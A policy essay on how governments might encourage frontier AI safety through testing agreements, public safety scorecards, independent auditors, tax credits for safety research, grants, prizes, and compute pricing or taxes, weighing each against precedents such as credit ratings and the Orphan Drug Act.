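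Five developers have signed testing agreements with it. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024, and their agreements continue under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The May announcement did not include Meta, which later signed the White House accord.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that the agreements let the government examine models before and after release, including in classified settings. Developers often supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed. Testers want these because a model that refuses to help make a weapon may still be capable of helping, and a determined user may find a way past the refusal. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

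The public has seen few of the results, and none since June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out that month's executive order. Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI keep publishing where possible. The published evaluations Budd cited were of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and he valued them partly for steering American businesses away from unsafe Chinese products. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that the center had stopped publishing its research.

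CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration also kept its voluntary testing framework confidential after finishing it in August. The government sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" alongside a classified benchmarking process. After a freedom of information lawsuit, the administration agreed with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project to release documents about the framework but then withheld the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

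CAISI would also struggle to act as an independent judge. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. One director lasted a few days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. ABC News later said that officials had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the center more attention and money.

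Officials could use secret results to decide who receives benefits. But outsiders could not check whether a favoured lab had earned its subsidy, and a lab that lost out could not compare its treatment with a rival's.

### A public scorecard

The *AI Safety Index*, whose fourth edition came out in July 2026, is the most detailed public comparison of the labs. Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains up to 3 June, using company documents, news reports, test results and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains. An A counts as 4 points, a C as 2 and an F as 0.

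| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
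| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The gap between the top three companies and the rest is large enough to take seriously, but the order within the top three is less certain. OpenAI is only 0.27 points ahead of Google DeepMind, and the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers disagreed by more than that. Anthropic (C+) and xAI (F) have both signed testing agreements with CAISI, which suggests that whether a lab has signed one is a poor way to tell labs apart.

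The index depends heavily on what companies choose to say, and the institute had to assume that their official reports were true. The five companies that answered its survey took the top five places, perhaps because open companies tend to be more careful or because their answers gave the reviewers more to give credit for. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition whose survey it did not answer. The evidence stops before July's break-in at Hugging Face, so OpenAI's grade does not reflect it.

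Some indicators measure agreement with the institute. One records whether a company has endorsed the institute's call for a ban on superintelligence, and another whether it answered the institute's survey. Both are in the information-sharing domain. Averaging the published letter grades for the other domains would put Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai and leave the other seven companies in place. These indicators therefore have little effect on the ranking, but a government that adopted the index unchanged would be rewarding labs for supporting a particular policy.

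The institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies like itself that publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that customers can run and modify the models themselves. Mistral has a point, since one indicator measures whether a company stops customers from training away a model's safeguards, which a company can't do once it has published the weights. But lost safeguards are a real risk, and a government would have to decide how much that risk matters before using such a score to hand out benefits.

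### When a benefit depends on the score

A proxy for safety can be reasonably accurate while nobody has much reason to manipulate it, but become unreliable once money depends on it. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are a well-documented case. A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. From 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission let brokers hold less capital against bonds rated highly by officially designated agencies. This made a high rating worth money whether or not the bond was safe.

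The banks that bundled mortgages into securities chose the agency that rated those securities and paid its fee. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bank that couldn't get the top rating, AAA, from one agency took its business to another, and how securities built on risky mortgages ended up with that rating. Investors trusted it until the housing market collapsed.

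Shopping around for a rating inflates ratings even when every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each have an independent 30% chance of judging a doubtful security to be AAA. A bank that can ask all three and use the best rating has a 66% chance of getting an AAA. A lab that can choose among auditors, as the White House accord allows, has the same advantage.

AI evaluations were under pressure of this kind before any government offered a subsidy. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that investors and other funders consider benchmark scores when they allocate money, and that people's responses to results change what later evaluations measure. Government benefits would add to the pressure and might also reduce evaluators' access. Labs probably give CAISI models without safeguards partly because little depends on the result. If a lab could lose $100 million in subsidised compute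 over a bad result, its lawyers would question handing over a model without safeguards. A government could avoid this problem by making the benefit conditional on full access, whatever the result.

### Who writes the test

Critics of such schemes expect large developers to write the test to suit themselves. This is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Large labs know their own models best, and they can easily afford a test whose cost would ruin a small competitor.

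The leading labs are trying to influence the standards. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, has set out its members' practices for using outside assessments "where appropriate", which gives a lot of discretion to whoever decides what is appropriate. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is meant to inform emerging standards. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress would allow government action only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. They object that this lets a developer decide which harms count. Some of this involvement is useful, because people who have never worked with frontier models would probably write a bad test. But it leaves the labs with a great deal of control over how they are judged.

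One proposed remedy is to have accredited outsiders assess developers. Accreditation alone is not enough, since the credit rating agencies had official status but were not independent of the banks that hired them. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose that one body accredit assessors and that a separately governed fund collect compulsory fees from AI companies, choose the assessor for each job and pay it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would also assign auditors, but would collect fees only from companies that opted in. The labs with the most to hide would presumably stay out unless a government offered its benefits only to those that joined.

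Congress considered this remedy for credit ratings in 2010, when the Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to securities. The final law ordered a study first, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up the board. AI companies might resist a similar plan just as successfully.

State laws have so far adopted parts of the remedy. Under a law passed in September 2026, California will approve qualified assessors, but no developer has to use one. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an annual audit from 2028, but its law names no body to approve the auditors, and each developer will hire its own. The law requires auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent", but someone will have to decide how an auditor can be financially independent of the company that pays it.

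Neutral assignment would also help less if every assessor came from the same small group. Kalkar and colleagues report that there are few qualified evaluators and that many of them are also staff of the labs or their contractors. They propose barring assessors from evaluating a company if they or their close relatives hold shares in it, and from selling a company they evaluate advice on fixing the problems they find. Shared opinions and friendships are harder to deal with, and training more evaluators will take years.

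Publishing the methods would let outsiders see whether a test measures anything important and whether assessors apply it equally to every lab, but it would also help labs prepare for the test. A reasonable compromise is to publish what a test covers and how assessors score it, but keep the questions secret until they are no longer in use. The assessors could also record their plan before they start, as Kalkar and colleagues suggest, so that they can't quietly drop a question when the answer is embarrassing. If a lab withholds evidence, assessors should be able to report "insufficient evidence", which would have to count as a failure for a lab seeking a subsidy.

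A right of appeal would protect a small or unpopular lab from a biased assessor. Under the proposal by Kalkar and colleagues, a lab could dispute a finding before a panel of assessors who had no part in the original assessment, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over access to information. But large labs can afford more appeals, and a lab that kept its benefit during an appeal would have a good reason to prolong it.

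Appeals also correct only the errors that hurt a lab. No lab will appeal against a result that is too favourable, just as no bank complained that its mortgages were rated too highly. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the oversight body re-examine a random sample of assessments, along with the most consequential ones and any that drew credible complaints. These checks would probably protect against capture better than appeals, because they would also cover results that suited both the lab and its assessor.

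## Tax credits and grants for safety work

Officials can run a tax credit for safety research without assessing how safe each lab is. The credit depends on how much a lab spends, so officials only have to decide which spending counts, though even that is hard. With a 25% credit, a lab that spends another $1 million on safety pays $750,000 of it, and taxpayers cover the rest. A $1 million project that is worth $800,000 to the lab therefore becomes profitable.

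It is less clear whether making safety work cheaper slows a race. A tax on compute makes fast development more expensive, but a safety credit does not, so a month's lead is worth as much to a lab as before. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026), in *Racing to Safety*, count this as an advantage, because tax incentives can make safety research profitable "without making capability research unprofitable". Politicians who want to beat China can therefore support a credit. It might slow labs slightly if the extra safety work took engineers and chips away from the next model, but a rich lab can hire more engineers, and the credit gives it slightly more money to do so.

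A credit could still reduce risk without slowing anyone. In Gan's model, labs responded to a larger safety share by racing faster, but the probability of catastrophe still fell. However, *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that without regulation, cautious labs will adopt new safety methods and slow down, while reckless labs will ignore them and pull ahead. This is a reasonable worry about methods that slow development or reduce performance. It applies less to methods that reduce the time or performance that labs lose to safety, such as an automated test that does a month's work in a day, and a government could target a credit at those.

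### The 25% proposal

Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group behind the September letter to Trump, proposed a tax credit for AI safety in March 2025. The group wanted Republicans to include it in that year's budget reconciliation package, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). Congress passed the package in July 2025 without the credit, and no such credit appears to have become law since.

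The group's two-page memo, *AI Security Tax Incentive*, sets the credit at 25% of qualifying spending and ends it after ten years. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run it. To claim it, a developer would have to:

- spend more on qualifying research than it did the year before;
- publish the findings, with redactions where security requires them;
- maintain and update a public "responsible scaling policy", which sets out how the lab will assess and control risks.

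Eight fields of research would qualify: governance, security against attackers, safety (meaning only robustness and fail-safe mechanisms), bias and fairness, alignment with human values, transparency, data privacy, and human-AI collaboration. Several have little to do with catastrophe, and some cover work that labs do anyway. Labs already have good commercial reasons to protect their models from theft, and research on human-AI collaboration could include a lot of ordinary product design.

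The publication duty would help other labs, and it might also stop some disguised capability work from being claimed as safety work. A lab that has found a way to make its models smarter probably won't tell its rivals for the sake of a 25% credit. Letting labs redact much of what they publish would weaken this effect.

The scaling policy requirement is weaker. *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's longer explanation by Haykel, adds that the policy must say what the lab would do if a model crossed a dangerous capability threshold. But neither document makes the credit depend on the lab following through, and several labs have already weakened such pledges.

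### What a lab would earn

The memo's wording allows the 25% credit to apply either to a lab's total safety spending or only to the increase. If a lab raised its spending from $400 million to $600 million, the credit would be $150 million on the first reading and $50 million on the second. Haykel's example suggests the first, because an imaginary developer called Matrix gets a credit of $10 million, which is 25% of all its $40 million in qualifying investments.

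Haykel then calls the $10 million the "tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income, which would make it a deduction, not a credit. At the 21% federal corporate tax rate, exempting $10 million of income saves only $2.1 million, so the subsidy would be about 5%. The phrase may well be a slip, since both documents otherwise describe a 25% credit. The table shows the lab's tax saving under each reading.

| How the formula works | Safety spending rises to $600m | Same, plus $100m of relabelled capability work | Safety spending stays at $400m, plus $100m relabelled |
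|---|---|---|---|
| 25% credit on the total | $150m | $175m | $125m |
| 25% credit on the excess | $50m | $75m | $25m |
| 25% of the total exempt from tax | $31.5m | $36.75m | $26.25m |

Relabelling $100 million of capability work as safety work earns the lab $25 million under either version of the credit, without any more safety work. The last column is more worrying. If the lab kept its real safety spending at $400 million and reported it honestly, it would get nothing, because its spending hadn't risen from the previous year. Under the total version, relabelling just $1 million would qualify it for a credit of about $100 million.

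A credit on the excess has no such cliff, but each extra dollar the lab spends this year also raises next year's baseline by a dollar, so the lab gains 25 cents now and loses 25 cents next year. A lasting increase therefore earns the credit only once. After five years at $600 million, the lab would have spent an extra $1 billion on safety and received $50 million for it.

Fast growth also makes the previous-year test easy to pass. If the lab's total research budget doubled from $4 billion to $8 billion, safety's share would fall from 10% to 7.5%, and the lab would still qualify. The group's stated aim is to correct the imbalance between capability and safety spending, and a baseline set as a share of all research spending would serve that aim better. A lab could then also claim in every year that it stayed above the baseline.

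### Credits for customers and repayment by unsafe labs

The law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel start from an estimate that labs spend "tens to hundreds of times more" on making AI powerful than on making it safe. This is plausible but hard to check, since companies rarely disclose their safety budgets. Some evidence comes from OpenAI, which promised in 2023 to give a safety team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then. According to *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel 2026), the team ended up with 1% to 2%. One team's compute is a poor guide to the industry's spending, but the episode suggests that a well-funded lab may still neglect safety work.

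One proposal would create a research credit, give customers a tax incentive to buy secure AI products, and take back tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work. In a review of a 2025 draft, the tax scholar Doron Narotzki lists alignment research, tests against attacks, interpretability research (into how a model reaches its answers) and staff training among the spending the credit would reward.

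The customer incentive could be much larger than the research credit. Arbel suggests that businesses might get a tax credit of, say, 10% of what they pay for a certified AI service. If customers spent $20 billion a year with one certified lab, they would save $2 billion. Foreign labs could qualify too. Arbel notes that Korean appliance makers and Japanese car makers redesigned products to meet American energy-efficiency standards.

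Because so much money would depend on the certificate, certifiers would face the same pressure to be lenient that credit rating agencies faced in the 2000s. The incentive would also increase demand for frontier AI, and labs would spend some of the extra revenue on developing it faster.

Recapture means that a lab would have to repay its tax benefits after a serious safety failure. In the toy model, labs slowed down when they stood to lose a payment in a disaster, so recapture ought to encourage some caution. But a lab would repay at most what it had claimed, so a reckless lab that never claimed anything would owe nothing. The 2025 draft also had escalating tax penalties, which would have applied to that lab, but the published framework keeps only recapture.

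Arbel calls the wider approach "catalytic regulation", which uses rewards instead of traditional mandates and penalties to direct competition towards safety. It also includes advantages in government purchasing and public honours for safety work. The case for it is partly political, since mandates have had little support in Washington. Arbel also argues that nobody yet knows enough about making AI safe to write good mandates, and that rewards could fund the research needed. Courts might later treat the resulting practices as the standard of reasonable care.

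### What happened with other tax credits

Arbel models the research credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which subsidises clinical trials of drugs for rare diseases. Companies had neglected these drugs because they would have few buyers. The Act's tax credit covered 50% of trial costs until Congress cut it to 25% in 2017. Bagley, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *The Orphan Drug Act at 35*, report that regulators approved 10 such drugs in the decade before the law and 274 from 2006 to 2015.

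The tax credit was only one reason for the increase. The same law gave companies seven years' protection from competitors, and prices for these drugs have since risen a great deal. *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (Yin, 2008) gives better evidence by studying new clinical trials disease by disease. According to the summary in *Pharmaceutical policy and innovation for rare diseases* (Alonso Ruiz, Large and colleagues, 2023), the law raised the number of new trials begun each year for an established rare disease by 69% on average.

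The rise lasted only for the more common of these diseases. For the rarest, companies brought forward some drugs soon after the law passed and then did little more. Yin argues that this is because a tax credit lowers the cost of research but doesn't increase later sales. For the same reason, a safety credit would probably do most for work that a lab can almost sell already, such as making a chatbot more reliable, and least for work with no obvious customer, such as finding out whether a model is hiding its aims.

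Drug companies also found that they could qualify by developing drugs for subdivisions of common diseases. Since 1984 a disease has counted as rare if fewer than 200,000 Americans have it, and a single subdivision could fall under that limit. According to Yin (2009), *R&D policy, agency costs and innovation in personalized medicine*, drugs for these subdivisions accounted for half of the research response to the law, and about 10% of that half would have happened without it.

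Some of the subdividing reflected better-targeted medicine. But an earlier draft, *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (2006), found that doctors prescribed these drugs much more often than the number of patients covered by the approvals would suggest. Companies seem to have won approval for a small group of patients and then sold the drugs to many others.

Claims also rose, from about $280 million in 2005 to about $1.5 billion in 2014 after inflation, according to RAPS's *House and Senate Pass Tax Overhaul*. Bagley and colleagues put them at $2.3 billion in 2017 and doubt whether the law still produces drugs that companies wouldn't develop anyway. This happened even though a regulator approved each drug's status using a test as simple as counting patients. The IRS would have no test that simple for alignment research.

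China's InnoCom scheme gives a direct measure of relabelling. It cut a firm's profit tax rate to 15% if its research spending exceeded a set share of revenue. Before 2008, the normal rate was 33% and the threshold was 5%. A firm with revenue of 100 million yuan, profits of 10 million and research spending of 4.9 million could therefore save about 1.8 million in tax by reporting slightly more than 0.1 million of extra research. The total version of the American proposal has a similar cliff at the previous year's spending.

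*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) looked for relabelling in firms' tax returns. Chinese accounts list research under administrative expenses, and other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the thresholds, which suggests that firms had reported some of them as research. The paper estimates that 24.2% of reported research was relabelled. Much of the response was real, though, and large firms reported 25% more research in 2011 because of the scheme. If the lab in the earlier example relabelled at the same rate, $145 million of its $600 million would be ordinary work, earning it $36 million.

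Chen and colleagues also find that a threshold can work better than a credit on every unit of spending when relabelling is easy, because fewer firms claim and auditors can examine each one more closely. This argument is weaker for frontier AI, which has so few developers that the IRS could audit every claim under either design. But the IRS would need staff who can tell alignment research from product development, and labs would be trying to hire the same people.

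### Subsidies compared with audits and fines

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, compares these policies in an economic model where one provider sells several competing firms access to its AI system. The firms might be travel agencies that lose money or reputation when their customer service chatbot gives bad advice. Both the provider and the firms can pay for extra safety training. The provider has some reason to do so because it can charge more for a safer system, but it may still do too little because it has to bargain over the fee and receives only part of the benefit.

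As long as the firms do some training of their own, the total amount of safety training behind each firm's model is

(βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

where b is the cost of accidents that training could prevent, λ is the firms' price of training, A is how strongly a firm's profits depend on its costs, and β is how quickly training reduces accidents. Take β = 1 as an illustration. A 25% subsidy to the firms cuts λ by a quarter and raises training by about 15%. A system of fines that raises b by a third has exactly the same effect, but the firms bear the cost instead of taxpayers. With audits, a regulator could simply require 15% more. Strict fines and audits reduce profits, however, and could delay the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market.

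The model also implies that credits for frontier developers may not increase the total amount of safety training. If firms are doing some training themselves, a modest subsidy to the provider doesn't change the total, because the firms cut back by as much as the provider adds. Subsidising the provider raises the total only when the firms do none.

Tsoy considers harms such as toxic output and bad advice, which customers notice and will pay to reduce, but excludes catastrophic risk. Most victims of a catastrophe would not be customers, so labs would have much less commercial reason to take care, and customers might have no safety work of their own to cut. The model also assumes perfect enforcement, so it leaves out the relabelling of other work as safety work and makes subsidies look better than they are.

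### Objections to a credit

A lab that gets $150 million back from the IRS can spend it on its next model. Arbel replies that a tax credit still affects how the lab spends its next dollar, because a research director assigning a new team or cluster of chips would find safety work cheaper than before, however rich the lab was. This is right about extra spending, but a credit on total safety spending also pays the lab $100 million for the $400 million it was already spending.

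Experience with other tax incentives suggests that much of the money does go to work companies had already planned. *The effects on clinical trial activity of direct funding and taxation policy*, a review of government support for medical trials, reports that an Australian tax incentive led companies to invest an extra $1.67 million for every $10 million they had already scheduled, a rate the review describes as high.

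Safety research can also make AI more capable. Arbel acknowledges that results on many safety tests rise along with general ability, so ordinary progress can look like safety progress. Arbel argues that labs already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational for them to risk their reputations on elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy. But a lab could divert the subsidy without an elaborate scheme, by doing the work it had already planned and recording it as safety spending.

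Some research has both safety and commercial uses, such as teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably. A government could restrict the tax credit to work with little commercial use, like tests for deception. This would exclude some good safety research, but it would waste less money.

A firm with no taxable profit gains little from an ordinary tax credit. Google and Meta can use one to reduce the tax on their advertising profits, while a start-up that spends all its revenue on chips can't use it yet. The credit might therefore help older companies gain ground, regardless of how careful they are. Companies can carry unused orphan drug credits forward to later years, which helps if they eventually make a profit. Haykel suggests making the safety credit refundable, so that a lab without a tax bill receives cash, or letting labs sell it. Either would largely solve the problem, although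 a refundable credit is close to a grant awarded without reviewing the project first.

The fairness objection is harder to answer. A factory owner has to pay for filters on the chimney, so it seems odd for the public to pay AI companies to avoid endangering it. Haykel replies that safety research benefits the public more than the company that pays for it, so companies do too little. That is a good reason to subsidise published research that every lab can use. But the eight fields also seem to cover a lab's work to guard its own models, and Haykel's argument gives little reason to subsidise that.

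Arbel would add that mandates are politically out of reach for now and that subsidies don't rule them out later. The second point seems too optimistic to me as a general rule, since companies that have collected a credit for ten years will probably resist doing the same work without it.

### Grants and prizes

With a grant, the government or its expert reviewers choose a project before paying for it. Grants can go to universities and non-profits, which owe no tax and have no product to promote. The Orphan Drug Act set up grants alongside its tax credit. The annual grant budget grew from $500,000 in 1983 to $30 million in 2012, and Alonso Ruiz and colleagues report that 33 of the products the grants supported had reached the market by January 2003. For AI, a grant might need to come with access to frontier models and the compute to study them, because outside researchers often have neither.

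With a prize, the government pays for a result, so a lab gains nothing by reclassifying its other expenses as safety work. But the result is hard to define. Judges could award a prize for a method that finds deliberately planted sabotage in 95% of test models, but "safe AI" is too vague to judge. Competitors also have to pay for the work upfront, which favours rich labs unless the organisers help with costs.

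Arbel proposes a presidential medal for about three organisations a year, which would have to publish some of their safety practices. The model is the Baldrige award for quality in American business, which carries no cash prize. An analysis commissioned by NIST estimated that award's benefits at about 820 times its costs. Arbel also cites a workplace safety programme whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industry's average, but workplaces that are already safe are the most likely to join. A medal would at least be cheap, and labs compete hard for researchers who might care about it.

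Congress has considered both grants and prizes. A House bill, H.R. 6402, would have the National Academy of Sciences set up grants for safe AI models and research. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists the bill's last action as referral to the House science committee on 3 December 2025. Congress.wiki's *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through Safe AI Research Grants* says that Congress would receive a detailed proposal and budget within a year, and that industry could influence the standards. According to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, a Senate bill, S. 3952, would create prize competitions that end after five years. The bill covers AI research and standards broadly, so the prizes would not necessarily go to safety work. Neither bill appears to have become law.

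## The price and supply of computing power

The price of compute affects a much larger part of a lab's budget than a tax credit for safety research does. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, so a 1% change in that spending would be worth nearly $7 billion.

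Compute is also physical, so officials can count chips or read an electricity meter without judging how careful a lab is. It depends on a few suppliers, chiefly Nvidia, which designs the chips; TSMC, which manufactures them; and ASML, which makes the machines TSMC uses.

It is harder to tell how computing power is being used than how much is being used. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites work showing that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. But safety research and capability research can look much the same from outside, so a rule about the amount of compute is easier to enforce than a rule about its use.

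### When expensive compute makes labs safer

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model how the price of compute affects safety. The answer isn't obvious, because safety research needs compute too. Each developer in the model buys compute at a price r and splits it between performance (Xₚ) and safety (Xₛ). This produces

performance: p = B × Xₚ^β

safety: s = A × Xₛ^α / p^θ

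A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of all developers' total performance. Its safety, s, is the odds that it causes no disaster, so s = 2 means odds of two to one, or a 67% chance, of no disaster. A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable, so a high θ means a high safety tax. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, which harms every developer.

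If a developer uses c times as much compute for both purposes, its safety is multiplied by c^(α − θβ). More compute therefore makes it safer only if α > θβ. A higher price makes developers buy less compute, so if developers are identical, a higher price improves safety if and only if θ > α/β.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose A and B are 1 and α and β are both ½, so that performance and safety each grow with the square root of compute. Two identical labs each use 16 units of compute for performance and 16 for safety. A higher price then makes them cut both to 4. Each lab's performance falls from 4 to 2. If θ is 2, its safety rises from 4/4² = ¼ to 2/2² = ½. The table gives the chance that neither lab causes a disaster.

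| θ | Cheap compute | Expensive compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | 34% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% |

The example fixes each lab's split at 50/50, whereas labs in the model choose their own. Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for many sets of values and found that the same condition held, but they didn't prove it.

Nobody knows the real value of θ. The paper cites a 2022 finding that the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models improved similarly with size, which might mean that cheap compute is good for safety. But getting a chatbot to refuse rude requests is weak evidence that people could control a system more capable than its supervisors.

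The condition also depends on how much safety research gains from compute. If safety research needs skilled people more than chips, α is low and expensive compute is more likely to help. With α at 0.2 and β at 0.5, for example, θ only has to exceed 0.4. As labs use AI models for more of their safety research, α probably rises, which weakens the case for making compute expensive.

### Cheap compute for one lab

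A government could also charge labs different prices for computing power. In the model, the chance of avoiding disaster approaches 100% as one lab's price falls towards zero, because its rivals can hardly compete and it can afford all the safety research it wants. A smaller discount may reduce safety instead, because the favoured lab is still in a close race and its rivals may cut corners to keep up.

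The result for very large subsidies assumes that labs care about performance only because it helps them win. Real labs also earn more from customers when their models improve, so a lab with nearly free compute might use a lot of it to go faster. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their claim would not be strictly true in that case.

The paper also compares subsidies that let one lab buy compute at half price, when one lab gets twice as much performance as its rival from the same compute. If θ is high, subsidising the stronger lab is better than subsidising the weaker one, because a bigger lead eases some of the pressure on the leader. At very high values of θ, no subsidy is better still. If θ is low and either lab can cause a disaster, subsidising the weaker lab is better, since it would otherwise cut corners to catch up.

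In the model, subsidising the more careful lab is better only in some cases. Suppose that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that one lab thinks safety is difficult while the other thinks it is easy. Subsidising the worried lab is better if their beliefs are far enough apart, but if they are closer together, the subsidy can do more good at the other lab.

The result can also reverse when the careful lab expects to lose more from a disaster. For many parameter values in the model, the government should then subsidise the less careful lab. A reckless lab cuts a lot of safety work under pressure, so relieving the pressure helps, whereas a careful lab keeps most of its safety work even when it is behind. A government would rightly hesitate to act on this, because it would give labs a reason to be reckless. That problem doesn't arise in the model because labs choose only once and the government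 already knows what they are like.

Jensen's summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that simply changing prices doesn't look especially promising. It calls a discount for labs that pass a safety audit "probably much better", although the paper doesn't model one.

### A tax on compute

A compute tax needs a base, which is what the government measures and charges for. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, count catastrophic risk among AI's externalities and recommend taxing something close to the harm that the company can reduce. If the danger comes from training more capable models, this points to a tax on training compute.

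Such a tax would have two large gaps. First, as Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, the tax base shrinks as training becomes more efficient. They are concerned about revenue, but the problem is just as serious for safety, because a lab that trained an equally dangerous model with half the compute would pay half the tax. Second, labs could relabel training as serving customers, because much of modern training consists of a model producing answers and learning from the good ones, which uses chips in much the same way.

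The taxes that American politicians have proposed or passed have simpler bases. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges data center operators 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to June 2028. It is the first tax of its kind in the country, according to *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026). The tax also covers electricity that operators generate themselves, so they can't avoid it by installing gas turbines.

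A data centre drawing a constant 100 megawatts would pay about $9.6 million a year in tax. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new AI data centre of that size brings in nearly $200 million a month at first, so the tax would take about 0.4% of that revenue. Virginia also keeps no more than $600 million a year and refunds the rest to operators in proportion to what they paid. Collections reach that cap at about 6.2 gigawatts of constant demand, and growth beyond that doesn't raise the industry's total tax after refunds.

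Virginia kept its sales tax exemption for data centres, which still saves them more than they pay under this tax. The exemption was worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026).

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*, would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour nationwide and divide the money among five funds, including ones for housing and highways. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would tax data centres' gross receipts at a "low single-digit rate" and end several tax breaks for new data centres.

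A company that uses its own data centre can easily avoid a receipts tax by not billing itself. The Senate staff would therefore estimate minimum receipts for the largest operators from their costs plus a normal profit, and tax either that estimate or their actual receipts, whichever was higher. They would tax data centres in space that serve American customers, but haven't decided what to do about data centres abroad.

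None of these measures charges a careful lab less than a careless one. Their sponsors mainly want to raise money for the people and places that AI affects, and the Senate staff expect construction to continue.

### The Brookings case against it

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in a study for the Brookings Institution, argue that a compute tax is a bad way to raise money while people are still the main consumers of what the economy produces. Computers are capital, and taxing capital discourages investment that would make everyone richer later. A government can raise the same money with less damage by taxing consumer purchases, including chatbot subscriptions. In their shorter article, *The future of tax policy*, they compare a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". The article states that Korinek serves unpaid on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council and that Anthropic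 had no input.

The study makes some exceptions. A government can tax rents, meaning profits above those needed to make an investment worthwhile, without discouraging investment. It may also use taxes to steer companies towards technology that helps workers instead of replacing them. And if AI systems one day own most capital and reinvest what they earn, taxes on people's wages and spending will miss most of the economy, so a government will have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. In the simplest model of this case, the best rate is 4% if people value next year's consumption 4% less than this year's.

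This is a good argument against relying on compute for revenue, but a much weaker one against a tax meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe, because the study doesn't count that risk among the harms of investment. If more compute makes a disaster more likely, deterring some investment is a benefit. Korinek and Lockwood already accept taxes that steer technology to protect wages, so it would be odd to reject a tax that steers it away from catastrophe.

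The more practical objections concern the tax rate and leakage. A modest tax would slow a lab very little. In the takeoff model that Gan uses in both papers, research speed depends on the square root of research compute. A tax that cut a lab's research compute by a tenth would lengthen an 18-month takeoff by less than three weeks. Even halving it would lengthen the takeoff only to 22 months, according to Gan.

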